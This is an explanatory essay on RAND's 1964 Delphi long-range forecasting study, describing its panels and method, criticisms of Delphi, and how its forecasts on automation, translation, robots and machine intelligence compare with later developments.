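# RAND's 1964 Long-Range Forecasting Study and Its Predictions on Automation and Intelligent Machines

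## What was the 1964 study, and how did its panels arrive at dates?

The RAND long-range forecasting study was an experiment of 1963 and 1964 in which 82 experts put dates on possible future events, from reliable weather forecasts to household robots and a base on Mars. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the procedure and results. Theodore Gordon was an aerospace engineer and a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, that did much of its work for the United States Air Force. Olaf Helmer was a mathematician and logician on RAND's staff. About two dozen of the events concerned automation and computing, which makes the paper one of the earliest systematic records of when experts expected machines to take over work that needed human intelligence.

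The paper, number P-2982 in a RAND series, gives its authors' views. RAND reproduced such papers as a courtesy to its staff, and a notice at the front says they should not be taken as the opinion of RAND or of its government and private sponsors.

RAND had reason to study the distant future because much of its advice concerned plans and policies whose effects lay decades away, and that advice already relied on assumptions about it. Gordon and Helmer wanted to look ten to fifty years ahead but found almost no tested techniques for doing so. They therefore aimed both to make forecasts and to learn how to make them. They wrote that a study like theirs could not hope to predict truly unexpected breakthroughs, only to narrow down the dates of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present.

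Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgment through repeated anonymous questionnaires, with a summary of the group's answers sent back between rounds. It was meant to keep the benefits of a committee without the influence of persuasive talkers, the pull of the majority, or members' refusal to retreat from views they had stated publicly. RAND had used the method before. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, describes an experiment from the early 1950s in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest at first, and about three times the lowest after five questionnaires. Bernice Brown, who also did much of the recording and analysis of the 1964 answers, calls the Gordon and Helmer study a first application of the method to long-range forecasting.

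### The respondents

Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population control, automation, space progress, war prevention and weapon systems. They approached about 150 people. Eighty-two answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those worked for RAND, 35 as staff and seven as consultants.

The respondents were 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, nine social scientists, five writers, four operations analysts and one military officer. The breakdown has no separate category for people who worked on computers. Thirty-one respondents from outside the RAND staff agreed to be named in the report. They include the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, who invented holography, and Richard Hamming, a mathematician known for error-correcting codes. The list does not show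 who sat on which panel, so it is unclear whether Hamming, for example, contributed to the computing forecasts.

The panels' memberships also overlapped. Every respondent received all six panels' questionnaires, with their own panel's on specially coloured paper, and some answered other panels' questionnaires as well. The organisers counted these people as members of those panels too.

### Four rounds, followed through one item

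Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. Gordon and Helmer illustrate the procedure with a few items from the Science panel, including one on drugs that alter personality.

In the first round, the organisers asked the panel to list inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, but did not ask for dates. They compiled 49 items from the replies, including the popular use of personality-control drugs.

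In the second round, the panel got the list back with a row of time intervals beside each item, running to 2013 and beyond. Each respondent divided 100 percentage points among the intervals according to how likely the event was to happen in each. From this the organisers worked out the respondent's 50% year, by which that person thought the event had an even chance of having happened. For example, someone who had assigned 50 points to the intervals up to the end of 1985 had a 50% year of 1985. The organisers took the median of the 50% years as the panel's forecast, and for the drugs this median date was 2050. They measured disagreement by the quartile range, which spans the middle half of the 50% years.

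By the third round, the panel agreed closely enough on ten of the 49 items for the organisers to announce a consensus and invite objections. From the other 39, the organisers picked 17 that seemed worth pursuing, including the one about drugs. They suspected that panelists had read that question in different ways, so they rewrote it to specify non-narcotic drugs in widespread, socially accepted use. Respondents now wrote down a 50% year directly, along with a 90% year, the year by which they were 90% sure. Anyone whose 50% year fell well outside the group's range had to give a brief reason.

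For the last round, the organisers told the panel that the majority expected the drugs by 2000, while a minority thought they would take fifty years or more because research had barely begun and the public would react badly. They also adjusted the wording again, this time to exclude alcohol.

| Round | Median date | Quartile range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2050 | 1984–2050 | 66 years |
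| 3 | 2000 | 1980–2033 | 53 years |
| 4 | 1983 | 1980–2000 | 20 years |

The forecast moved by 67 years within a few months, too short a time for changes in pharmacology to explain the shift. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that the sharper wording had narrowed the range, but they were even less sure that it explained the shift in the median, since the panel's membership had also changed. The respondents did not simply copy the majority date they had just been shown, as their final median was 17 years earlier. But it is hard to say how much of the movement came from reconsidering and how much from answering a different question. The same doubt applies to the IQ-test item, which the organisers also reworded between rounds.

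### What the dates mean

In the second round, the panel's answers on reliable weather forecasts had a median date of 1975 and a quartile range of 1972 to 1988. Each respondent had estimated the year by which the event had an even chance of happening. A quarter of them chose a year before 1972, half chose one before 1975, and a quarter chose one after 1988. The range shows how much the respondents differed from one another, not a 50% chance that the event would fall between 1972 and 1988. If every respondent had written 1975, the range would have had no width, but each would still have thought it as likely as not that reliable forecasts would come after 1975.

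If the respondents judged the even-odds dates well, about half of the events should happen after their median dates, so a late event is not by itself a failed prediction.

The gap between the 50% and 90% years reflects the respondents' uncertainty. For events with a 50% year no later than 2000, Gordon and Helmer found that the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far off. An event with a 50% chance of happening by 1984, twenty years after the paper came out, would therefore typically reach 90% only around 2000.

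The panelists' disagreement grew roughly in proportion to how far ahead the median date was. If the median was *x* years ahead, the quartile range ran on average from about 2*x*/3 to 5*x*/3 years ahead, a width of about *x* years. An event with a median date of 2000 would have a range of roughly 1988 to 2024. Two thirds of that range falls after the median because panelists who expected later dates were spread out much further than those who expected earlier ones, and some answered "never".

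The panellists' answers moved closer together over the rounds. On questions that the organisers asked more than once, the final quartile range was typically about five eighths as wide as the original one. The ratio was 0.60 for the Science panel, 0.61 for weapons and 0.63 for space. The Automation panel converged least, at 0.73. These figures somewhat overstate the convergence, because the organisers had dropped a number of questions that they thought unimportant and on which the first answers diverged widely. Panellists also continued to disagree on some of the questions that were kept. The space panel agreed that people would one day make rocket propellant on the Moon, but its dates still ranged from 1980 to 2020.

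### The faults the authors admitted

Gordon and Helmer spent several pages on what had gone wrong. Many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and they had sometimes asked for a single date for something that was bound to come gradually. One respondent pointed out that two people who agreed on all the technology could give dates at opposite ends of the range because they had understood the question differently.

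The panellists' competence was also uneven. Each panel's questions covered so much ground that no one could be expert in all of it, and the volunteers from other panels made this slightly worse. Another respondent would have preferred one expert to several "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers". The authors favoured asking respondents to rate their own competence on each question, which the 1964 study had not done.

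They also partly accepted the criticism that medians hide the outlier who may turn out to be right. A Delphi panel is supposed to hear the case for an unusual view before rejecting it. They said they had not pressed hard enough for the minority's reasons or given the rest of the panel a proper chance to criticise those reasons, and that some items that deserved more thought had dropped out early.

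The panels also had severe turnover. The Automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in its four rounds, and only 15% of its members answered all four. The published percentages fit a panel of 26 people, of whom four answered every round and eleven answered only one. At least nine of the 19 who settled the final dates had not taken part in the first round. Gordon and Helmer had no doubt that too many substitutions hindered convergence. But turnover probably does not explain the Automation panel's weak convergence, at least not by itself, because only 8% of the Science panel answered every round and that panel converged the most.

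### Is agreement evidence of accuracy?

RAND tested whether feedback made a panel more accurate in a small 1964 experiment called "Twenty Questions", which Brown describes. Members of the RAND staff answered numerical almanac questions whose answers the organisers could look up. One group went through four questionnaires with feedback, while a control group answered twice without it. The feedback group reached a sharper consensus, but its second-round medians were no more accurate than the control group's. The control group also converged, just from being asked to think again.

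The harshest criticism of Delphi also came from RAND. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Harold Sackman urged governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until someone could establish its principles experimentally. He argued that the method's originators had treated it with some caution until the Gordon and Helmer study made it internationally famous.

Sackman's central argument is that Delphi consensus is group suggestion. He compares it to an experiment the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. People in a completely dark room look at a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because they have nothing to compare it with. Alone, they give widely different estimates of how far it moved. Once they hear each other's estimates, their answers converge within three or four sessions. Delphi panels also tend to settle in three or four rounds. Sackman adds that Norman Dalkey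 found in experiments at RAND in 1969 that showing people the group's median was enough to produce consensus, with or without reasons.

This is a plausible explanation of why ranges shrink, and it fits the "Twenty Questions" result. It fits the drug item less well, because the median there moved past the figure the panel had been shown. But that is a weak counterexample, since it is only one item and it had been reworded.

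Sackman's criticism of vagueness is stronger. He objects that each respondent would imagine a different scenario for items on the 1964 list such as "automated rapid transit" and "widespread use of robot services". If researchers later ask new experts whether such a thing has happened, they are only checking one opinion against another. This problem affects any attempt to score the 1964 forecasts, though it is worse for some items than for others. Sackman also doubts that respondents gave the questions much thought. When he timed himself on another organisation's 207-item Delphi questionnaire, he averaged 19 seconds a question.

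An informal classroom exercise by Sackman suggests that a good part of what the panels knew was common knowledge among educated people. Over several years, he had graduate students rank the 1964 automation and science events by expected order of arrival before seeing the published results. Their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the panels' median dates. Sackman lists the exercise's defects, including that the students were guessing some six years later. It also compares only the order of events, so it can't show whether the students' dates would have been better or worse than the panels'. Dalkey's work, as Sackman describes it, also casts doubt on the advantage of expertise. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about an almanac question did no better than the whole group, although a follow-up study found some gain from using such ratings more selectively.

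Brown, however, reports an experiment that favored Delphi. Robert Campbell split two graduate seminars in business forecasting at random and had them predict 16 economic series for the first quarter of 1966. The Delphi groups were more accurate than the groups that used ordinary methods and talked freely. Sackman replies that the comparison was unintentionally biased against the discussion groups, because they had no leader and had to work to a fixed timetable, and that the 16 series were not independent of one another. He also cites a 1970 study of software estimates in which people who met face to face did substantially better than a Delphi panel. All these tests involved short-range forecasts, so they provide rather little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for 2000.

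Gordon and Helmer had anticipated much of this criticism. They did not claim that their forecasts were reliable, but they argued that the usual objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to casual guessing. Governments plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead whether or not anyone can predict that far, so the plans will draw on somebody's intuition. Gordon and Helmer thought it better to collect that intuition systematically from people who know the field and can read each other's reasons.

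That is a fair reply to the complaints about vague questions and hasty answers, which are true of most committees. But it assumes that orderly guessing is at least slightly more accurate than casual guessing, and the 1964 study had no comparison group that could show this. The procedure did produce a written list of dated events, which round-table discussions seldom do, and later readers can compare that list with what happened.

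## Which automation and computing predictions came true, and when?

Gordon and Helmer had to tell their panellists how to date a gradual development, so the second questionnaire asked when its effect on society would stop being negligible. This is a workable test, and regular use in at least one industrial country is enough to meet it, though a laboratory demonstration is not. Items with the word "widespread" should count only once most of the people or organisations with a use for the technology have it.

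All the median dates in the table below have passed, so if the panels judged their even-odds dates well, seven or eight of the 15 events should have happened by their medians. As a second test, the table estimates the 90% years by multiplying the number of years from 1964 to each median by the typical ratio of 1.8, except for the two events dated after 2000, which that ratio does not cover.

| Forecast | Median date | Typical 90% year | Approximate arrival | Verdict |
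|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators (Science panel) | 1972 | 1978 | About 1970, for rough drafts | On time |
| Computer tracking of all aircraft | 1974 | 1982 | 1975, for flights under radar control in the US | On time, except for "all" |
| Direct links from stores to banks | 1974 | 1982 | Early 1980s | Somewhat late |
| Automatic libraries that find and copy material | 1976 | 1986 | Mid-1990s | About 20 years late |
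| Automated look-up of legal information | 1978 | 1989 | 1973 | Early |
| Language translators with correct grammar | 1978 or 1979 | About 1990 | Late 2010s | About 40 years late |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1991 | Routine business decisions from the 1980s | Partly |
| Central data store with wide access (Science panel) | 1980 | 1993 | Mid-1990s | About 15 years late, and not central |
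| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1985 | 2002 | Mid-2000s | About 20 years late |
| Widespread household and service robots | 1988 | 2007 | Floor cleaners from 2002 | Partly, and late |
| Widespread automated tax collection | 1988 | 2007 | 1988 in Denmark | Partly, on time |
| Universal language from automated communication | 2000 | 2029 | None | Has not happened |
| Legislation by automated popular vote | 2000 | 2029 | None | Has not happened |
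| Automated highways and car autopilots | 2002 | – | Driverless taxis from 2020 | Partly, and late |
| Newspapers printed in the home | 2005 | – | Mid-1990s, on screens | Early, in another form |

Gordon and Helmer published most of the medians only as peaks on a bar chart, so dates read from it can be off by a year or so. The chart lists events in order of median date, and grammatical translation falls between legal look-up and management decisions, so the median for translation must be 1978 or 1979.

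Three of the 15 events clearly arrived by about their median dates: rough translation, aircraft tracking and legal look-up. Including Danish tax collection and on-screen newspapers would bring the total to five, still short of the seven or eight expected if the median dates were well calibrated. Eleven of the events have passed their 90% years. If the respondents had judged their own certainty well, about one of the eleven should have missed that year, but at least four clearly did: automatic libraries, grammatical translation, management decisions and robots. These counts are rough, because there are so few events and several depended on the same progress in computing, but they suggest that the panels were somewhat too optimistic about the dates and much too sure of them.

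The predictions that came true mostly involved storing, finding and sending records. Lexis, a service that let lawyers search the full text of cases from a terminal, opened in 1973. In January 1974, a savings and loan association in Lincoln, Nebraska, put terminals in two supermarkets so that customers could move money in and out of their accounts. Most American shops were not linked to banks until several years later. By 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration was using computers to track radar returns at all its control centres in the continental United States, although small aircraft in uncontrolled airspace were still not tracked.

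Some predictions failed more for political reasons than technical ones. One item described tax offices with access to "all business records." In 1988 Denmark began sending people tax returns pre-filled with data from employers and banks, but no large country has given its tax office that much access. A minority of the panel had foreseen a long delay because of legal difficulties and political conservatism. Another item, automated voting, referred to making laws by electronic plebiscite. Computers have been able to count such votes for decades, but no country makes its laws that way.

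The panel's final median date for a universal language was 2000, although the fourth questionnaire recorded the view that such a language might become possible but would never develop, because automation would make it less necessary. That view is close to what happened, as people now use translation software instead.

The minority's reasons were not always better than the majority's. Some panellists doubted that computers would soon interpret medical symptoms, because symptoms are hard to put into numbers and because bacteria and viruses change, so the rules for diagnosis would need constant revision. But in a test, MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics about as well as specialists did. Hospitals never adopted it. The panel was about right on when computers would be able to interpret symptoms, but doctors and patients began using them for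 this two decades later than it predicted.

In a short popular article for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) writes that many of the predictions came true, and gives language translators, grammar assistants and artificial organs as examples. Bauman does not compare arrival years with the predicted ones, so translation counts as a success however late it came. The article also makes the strangest forecasts look more marginal than they were, because it attributes the idea of controlling gravity and lifting enemy troops off the ground to one panellist. The Science panel's median date for gravity control was 2063, and Gordon and Helmer themselves suggested lifting troops as a military use.

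### Machine translation

The two panels' translation predictions differ by only a few words, but one was a success and the other was one of the worst misses on the list. The Science panel predicted a date for "automated language translators", with no condition on quality. The Automation panel's second questionnaire had two items on translation, and the one that reached the final list required correct grammar.

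In 1964 researchers already seemed to be solving machine translation. Ten years earlier, IBM and Georgetown University had shown a computer translating Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. RAND also had a project, which Ziehe and Harper (1960) described in *RAND Corporation Presentation* at a conference of federally funded translation researchers. But in 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding collapsed.

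Even so, the looser forecast was right. By the date the Science panel gave, the United States Air Force was using computers to make rough translations of Russian technical papers, and in 1977 a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts from English into French. The Air Force system worked because its readers could put up with bad prose, and the Canadian one worked because the forecasts hardly varied in wording.

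Grammatical translation of ordinary text took about forty years longer than the Automation panel expected. Programs based on hand-written rules could not handle a language's many exceptions, or words whose meaning depends on context. Computers overcame these problems by learning from very large collections of existing translations, which required far more text and computing power than anyone had in the 1970s. In 2016, Google switched its translation service to neural networks, which are programs that learn from such examples. In August 2025, it added live translation of spoken conversation in more than 70 languages.

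The panel misjudged when machine translation with correct grammar would become feasible. Adoption caused almost no delay, since hundreds of millions of people were already using the poorer versions. The panellists seem to have expected correct grammar to come as a refinement within a few years of the first translators, but it required a different method.

### Self-driving cars

The item "Automated highways and adaptive automobile autopilots" combines two inventions. Much of the equipment for an automated highway is in the road, while an autopilot's is in the car. When the panel met, engineers at General Motors and the electronics company RCA had already tested cars that steered by following a cable under the pavement, so the automated highway was the more obvious approach.

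Automated driving technology worked before the panel's median date of 2002. In August 1997, a consortium backed by the US government ran about twenty hands-free vehicles on a stretch of motorway near San Diego. Some followed magnets set in the road. But drivers gain little from automated cars without automated roads, and governments have little reason to rebuild roads for cars that hardly anyone owns. The federal government soon withdrew its support.

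Developers then put the equipment in the car, using cameras, radar, laser sensors and detailed maps, so the car had to interpret ordinary traffic. In 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in part of Phoenix. By April 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid trips a week in several American cities, and in November 2025 it began taking passengers on motorways. Most privately owned cars with an "autopilot" still need an attentive driver.

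The panel was right that automated driving on a prepared road would be feasible by about 2002. It was wrong about adoption and about the form it would take, because the roads are still ordinary. The delay is also a smaller error than it seems, because if this item followed the average pattern of disagreement, about a quarter of the respondents expected it after 2027 or never.

### Household robots

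The panel was also asked when robots would be widely used as refuse collectors, sewer inspectors and "household slaves". Cities now send wheeled cameras through their sewers, and many refuse trucks lift bins with a mechanical arm. These machines save labour, but a person usually operates them, so they are probably not what the panel meant by robots.

The first home robot to sell in large numbers was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that the American company iRobot introduced in 2002. iRobot sold more than 50 million robots before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, under pressure from cheaper competitors. Robots that do general housework are still at an early stage. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 human-shaped home robot, and told buyers that an employee could remotely guide it through chores it had not yet learned.

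In forecasting household robots, the panel mainly misjudged how feasible they were. To pick up a sock from under a chair, a robot has to recognise a soft object in any shape, reach it without knocking anything over and grip it correctly, in a room that nobody has arranged for it. Industrial robots avoid these problems because factories bring them the same part in the same position every time. The panel expected household robots slightly before a machine that could pass an IQ test, but the machine that could pass an IQ test came first.

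The panel was also partly wrong about the form household automation would take. Single-purpose machines, such as the dishwashers already on sale in 1964, have automated a good deal of housework. Gordon and Helmer may have doubted the date themselves. They mention "menial robot services" in their sketch of the year 2000, but include household robots only in their sketch of 2100.

### Ideas that disappeared from the list

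The Automation panel's second questionnaire listed 38 possible developments, 14 of which are missing from the final results. The missing items included pocket-sized personal computers, a permanent telephone number for each individual, remote medical monitoring, payment only by credit card, and computers that would make most legal decisions.

Several of these predictions proved more accurate than the ones that remained. Hewlett-Packard sold a programmable pocket calculator in 1974, and smartphones made pocket computers common after 2007. Since 2003, Americans have been able to keep their mobile numbers when they switch carriers, so many now keep the same number for most of their adult lives. Doctors routinely use remote monitoring for heart patients at home.

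The organisers may well have cut the pocket computer because it looked like a convenience beside automated national planning. Such cuts mean the final list understates what the panellists imagined, though they deserve only limited credit for ideas without a published date. The omission also hid a connection between the items, since a phone now serves as newspaper, library, translator and link to the bank.

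Others at RAND soon gave small computers more weight. In *The Computer in Your Future*, Ware (1967) predicted that computers would be small, powerful, cheap and easy to use, and suggested that a cable might bring video, data and computing into every home. He still included a "facsimile newspaper" among the services, much as the 1964 panel had. Both forecasts were right about electronic delivery, but readers did not need a printed copy.

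### Military uses

Gordon and Helmer searched the other panels' results for developments that might matter to future weapon systems, and added their own guesses about how armed forces could use them. They thought computer tracking would let the Air Defense Command follow every aircraft, and that automatic management decisions could make military procurement more efficient and help commanders direct combat.

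The weapons panel's list included using computers to piece together intelligence reports, and an "automated tactical capability" made up of battlefield computers, robot sentries and television surveillance. Gordon and Helmer described a 1984 in which armies already used such a system. The United States Army had computers directing artillery fire by then, but robot sentries came later. South Korea was testing armed ones on its border with North Korea around 2010.

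### Other forecasts from the same years

The best comparison is with *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had a good enough average rating to count as accurate.

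Kahn and Wiener's 45% success rate looks similar to the RAND panels' record, but they had claimed much more certainty. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, works out how much from their separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of about 83%, so anything on the main list should have been more likely than that, and 45% is very poor. For the RAND medians, 50% would have been perfect, so five out of 15 on a lenient count is a smaller error. Muehlhauser also cautions that it is hard to tell which successes were impressive and which were obvious in both sets of forecasts, because nobody asked a comparable group of experts at the time how likely each event was.

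Other evidence also suggests that forecasters of the period expected developments too soon. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. The forum post *Futurism’s Track Record* describes a similar pattern across many older predictions. Its author's impression, based on wide reading rather than a systematic survey, is that futurists are fairly good at predicting what will be technically feasible, but often too optimistic about when, and poor at predicting social consequences or the details of which technologies will succeed. This fits self-driving cars well, but it fits grammatical translation less well because the experts misjudged how hard that technical problem was.

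Albright also found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were correct, against less than half in all the other fields. He attributes the difference to computing's steadily falling cost and rising power, trends that a forecaster in 1967 could extend. This also helps explain the 1964 results. Cheaper storage and faster machines made legal look-up and electronic payments practical, but a grammatical translation or a robot that could tidy a room also required programs that nobody in 1964 knew how to write.

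## What did the panels expect of intelligent machines, and were they right?

Gordon and Helmer's first question about machine intelligence was very broad. In the second round, they asked both the Automation and Science panels when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". The Automation panel's form listed the question under social developments, just below a universal language.

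Neither panel expected intelligent machines soon. The Automation panel's quartile range extended to "never", so about a quarter of its respondents thought such machines would never arrive. The panel's median is illegible in the archived scan. The Science panel apparently agreed that they would not arrive within fifty years, if ever. The organisers invited objections to that consensus, then left the item out of the panel's published results, although they included an item on telepathy.

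The researchers replaced the Automation panel's question with one that had a clearer test, asking when a machine would exist that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, as only one or two people in 2,000 do. In the last round they added that "comprehends" referred only to behaviour, meaning that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

| Round | Event | Median date | Quartile range |
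|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Machines become the most significant intelligence on earth | Unknown | Runs to "never" |
| 3 | A machine comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1995 | 1985–2025 |
| 4 | The same, with "comprehends" defined by behaviour | 1990 | 1984–2000 |

The 1990 date is therefore not a forecast of human-level AI, since a machine could meet the final definition without being able to learn a job, hold a conversation or want anything. The definition alone may not explain the five-year shift in the last round. The organisers had also passed on a minority's argument that the machine would arrive within 20 years because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then.

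Gordon and Helmer left the definition from the panel's last questionnaire out of their summary of the results. In their sketch of the year 2000, automation has advanced from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which most readers would take to mean machines with the all-round ability of a very clever person. Coefficient Giving, an American grant-making organisation, quotes the sentence in a discussion of how hard it is to judge old forecasts, and asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, which it would under the questionnaire's definition.

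### When did a machine pass?

Programs that solve one type of IQ puzzle have existed since the year of the study. In 1964 Thomas Evans of MIT published a program that answered questions of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" about simple figures, roughly as well as a high-school student. In 1990, the panel's median year, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University described a program that solved 32 of 34 problems from Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern. It did as well as the best students they tested. But the researchers had to describe the pictures to both programs by hand, and neither program could do anything else. In 2012 a group in Gothenburg reported a program that scored 150, but only on number sequences.

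None of these programs fulfils the forecast. A standard IQ test covers vocabulary, general knowledge, arithmetic and several kinds of reasoning, and the machine has to read the questions itself.

ChatGPT is the first system with a good claim to meeting the forecast. In March 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave it the verbal parts of the Wechsler test, the most widely used IQ test for adults, and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. The forecast said only that diagrams might "possibly" accompany the questions, so a purely verbal test seems to satisfy it.

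Machines took longer to do well on questions that use diagrams. In 2024 Google researchers gave several models a newer version of the Wechsler test. The models typically scored in the top few per cent of people on verbal questions, but those that could process images scored in the bottom tenth on visual reasoning. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored about 136 on an online pattern test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the high-IQ society. Later models have done better, but the test's scores stop at 145, so it can't be used to tell whether a machine has passed 150. If the predicted machine must also solve diagrams, it arrived in 2025 at the earliest, and it is hard to be more exact.

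Even if the event is dated to 2023, it came 33 years after the median forecast. Based on the study's average patterns, a median of 1990 would have a quartile range of about 1981 to 2007 and a 90% year near 2011. The Automation panel's range was ten years narrower, so its members agreed unusually closely, but the event came at least twelve years after the estimated 90% year. In the previous round, the upper end of the range had been 2025, which was about right. The extra round of questions made the published range look more precise, but the range no longer included the true date.

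Gordon never scored this forecast. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) lists 13 of the study's successes and five of its big misses, after what Gordon calls a cursory review. All the successes come from the Science panel's list, and he mentions neither the IQ-test item nor man-machine symbiosis.

### Does an IQ score mean the same thing for a machine?

One reason for doubt is that the answers may have been in the model's training data. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, which includes many IQ tests and discussions of their solutions. The journalist Maxim Lott, who regularly tests AI models, therefore also gives them a set of questions that has never been online. On that set o3 scored about 116, some 20 points lower than on the Mensa test. Some of the gap may be because the offline questions are harder, but prior exposure to the answers would make a model's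 score invalid, as it would a person's.

Even if every question were new, a machine's IQ score would still be a poor guide to its other abilities. Psychologists use IQ tests because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so a person's score helps predict how they will cope with school or work. Machines don't follow this pattern. The models in the Google study scored near the top of the human range in one part of a test and near the bottom in another. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe of Monash University described an even clearer example. The program had fewer than 1,000 lines and got roughly average scores on several IQ tests by applying simple tricks to common types of question, but it would have been useless for anything else.

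The organisers replaced an important question with one they could check, about a machine's IQ score, and assumed that the answer to the second would help answer the first. That assumption would probably have been wrong for a machine in 1990. It holds better for current models, which can also write software, summarise legal documents and explain their answers, but people know about these abilities from watching the models use them, not from the IQ score.

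The original question is still hard to answer because "significant" could mean several things, including ability and influence over events. AI systems now outperform nearly everyone at a growing share of intellectual work, including parts of mathematics and programming, but people still decide which systems to build and what to use them for. The Science panel's apparent answer has held up better than the IQ forecast, though it is too early to judge the "if ever". The fifty-year period in that answer ended around 2013, when no computer was close to being the most significant intelligence in either sense.

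### Computers with motives, and computers as colleagues

The Automation panel's median date for building computers with "motivation by education" on a production line was 1986. Gordon and Helmer do not explain the phrase, but an earlier version added that the machines might have individual differences. The panellists may have imagined a factory making identical computers that would then acquire their own aims through training.

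No factory made such computers in 1986. That year David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in a famous paper that networks of simple artificial neurons could learn useful patterns from examples, but these networks had nothing like a motive. The idea came closer to reality in early 2022, when OpenAI described how it had trained a language model to follow instructions by rewarding the kind of answers people rated highly. Developers now shape much of a model's behaviour this way. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting tendencies count as motives.

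The panel was wrong about the production line. Training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. Developers train one model and run many identical copies, so the individual differences never appear.

In its last questionnaire, the Science panel judged eight trends in how scientists might work, one of which was the widespread use of intelligent machines as "colleagues" rather than "servants" or "slaves". The panel agreed that four of the eight were both desirable and likely, including automated information retrieval and more cooperation between disciplines. The use of machines as colleagues was not among them, and Gordon and Helmer put the idea on their own list of surprises. No one gave it a date, so its timing can't be judged.

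The prediction has partly come true. In February 2025 Google introduced a system called "AI co-scientist", which proposes, criticises and ranks hypotheses. Biologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer they had already worked out but not yet published. People still chose the question and did the experiments. In mathematics and programming, which need no laboratory, AI systems can now do most of the work on some problems. But a colleague also takes responsibility for joint work, and leading scientific journals refuse to list AI systems as authors because they can't do that.

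### Man-machine symbiosis

In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider used the term "man-computer symbiosis" for close cooperation in which people set the goals and evaluate the results while computers do the routine work. Many people who work with computers now do something like this. The RAND panels estimated when people would have something more radical, a direct electromechanical link between the brain and a computer that would extend a person's intelligence.

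The panellists disagreed widely about when man-machine symbiosis would arrive. The Automation panel's median was 2010, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2600, and the Science panel's was 2020, with a range from 1990 to "never". The organisers suspected that some of the Science panel's disagreement came from different readings of the question. An early version of the Automation panel's item appears to have covered only electrical "brain pick-offs" for command signals, a much less ambitious idea. Gordon and Helmer left symbiosis out of their sketch of the world in 2000 and called it a "distinct possibility" for 2100, though they suggested that it might help soldiers fight in space.

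Existing brain implants mostly carry command signals or restore lost abilities. In 2004 Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down, began moving a computer cursor using electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant had let a man with motor neurone disease communicate by turning his attempts at speech into text, with about 97% of the words correct. Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, put its first implant in a paralysed man in January 2024, and he used it to play chess on a computer.

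These devices belong with a different item on the Automation panel's list, "electronic prosthesis", whose examples were radar for the blind and powered limbs. On the chart, its median falls between 1979 and 1985. That was a good forecast, since American regulators approved the first cochlear implant in 1984. Cochlear implants let some deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, and surgeons have since fitted more than a million people with them.

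No implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent. Robert Hampson and colleagues came closest in a 2018 experiment with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They recorded the brain activity that went with correct answers in a memory task, then stimulated the brain with similar patterns. The patients' recall improved by about a third. But many of these patients had poor memories to begin with, so this was closer to repairing memory than extending it. The Science panel also gave a median date of 2600 for education by recording information directly on the brain. Bauman writes that Pentagon researchers have implanted information in the brains of mice, but that nobody has yet done so in humans.

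Both median dates for symbiosis have passed without it happening, probably mainly because healthy people have little to gain from a brain implant. They can already read a screen quickly and type or speak a question, while an implant requires brain surgery and, for now, sends information to a computer more slowly than speech. Computers have extended what people can do intellectually, but people use them through screens and keyboards.

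### Were early AI forecasters generally too optimistic?

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known forecasts of the period. In a 1957 talk, he said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, write music that critics valued, and discover and prove an important new theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Simon was right about what computers would be able to do, but these two achievements took about forty years.

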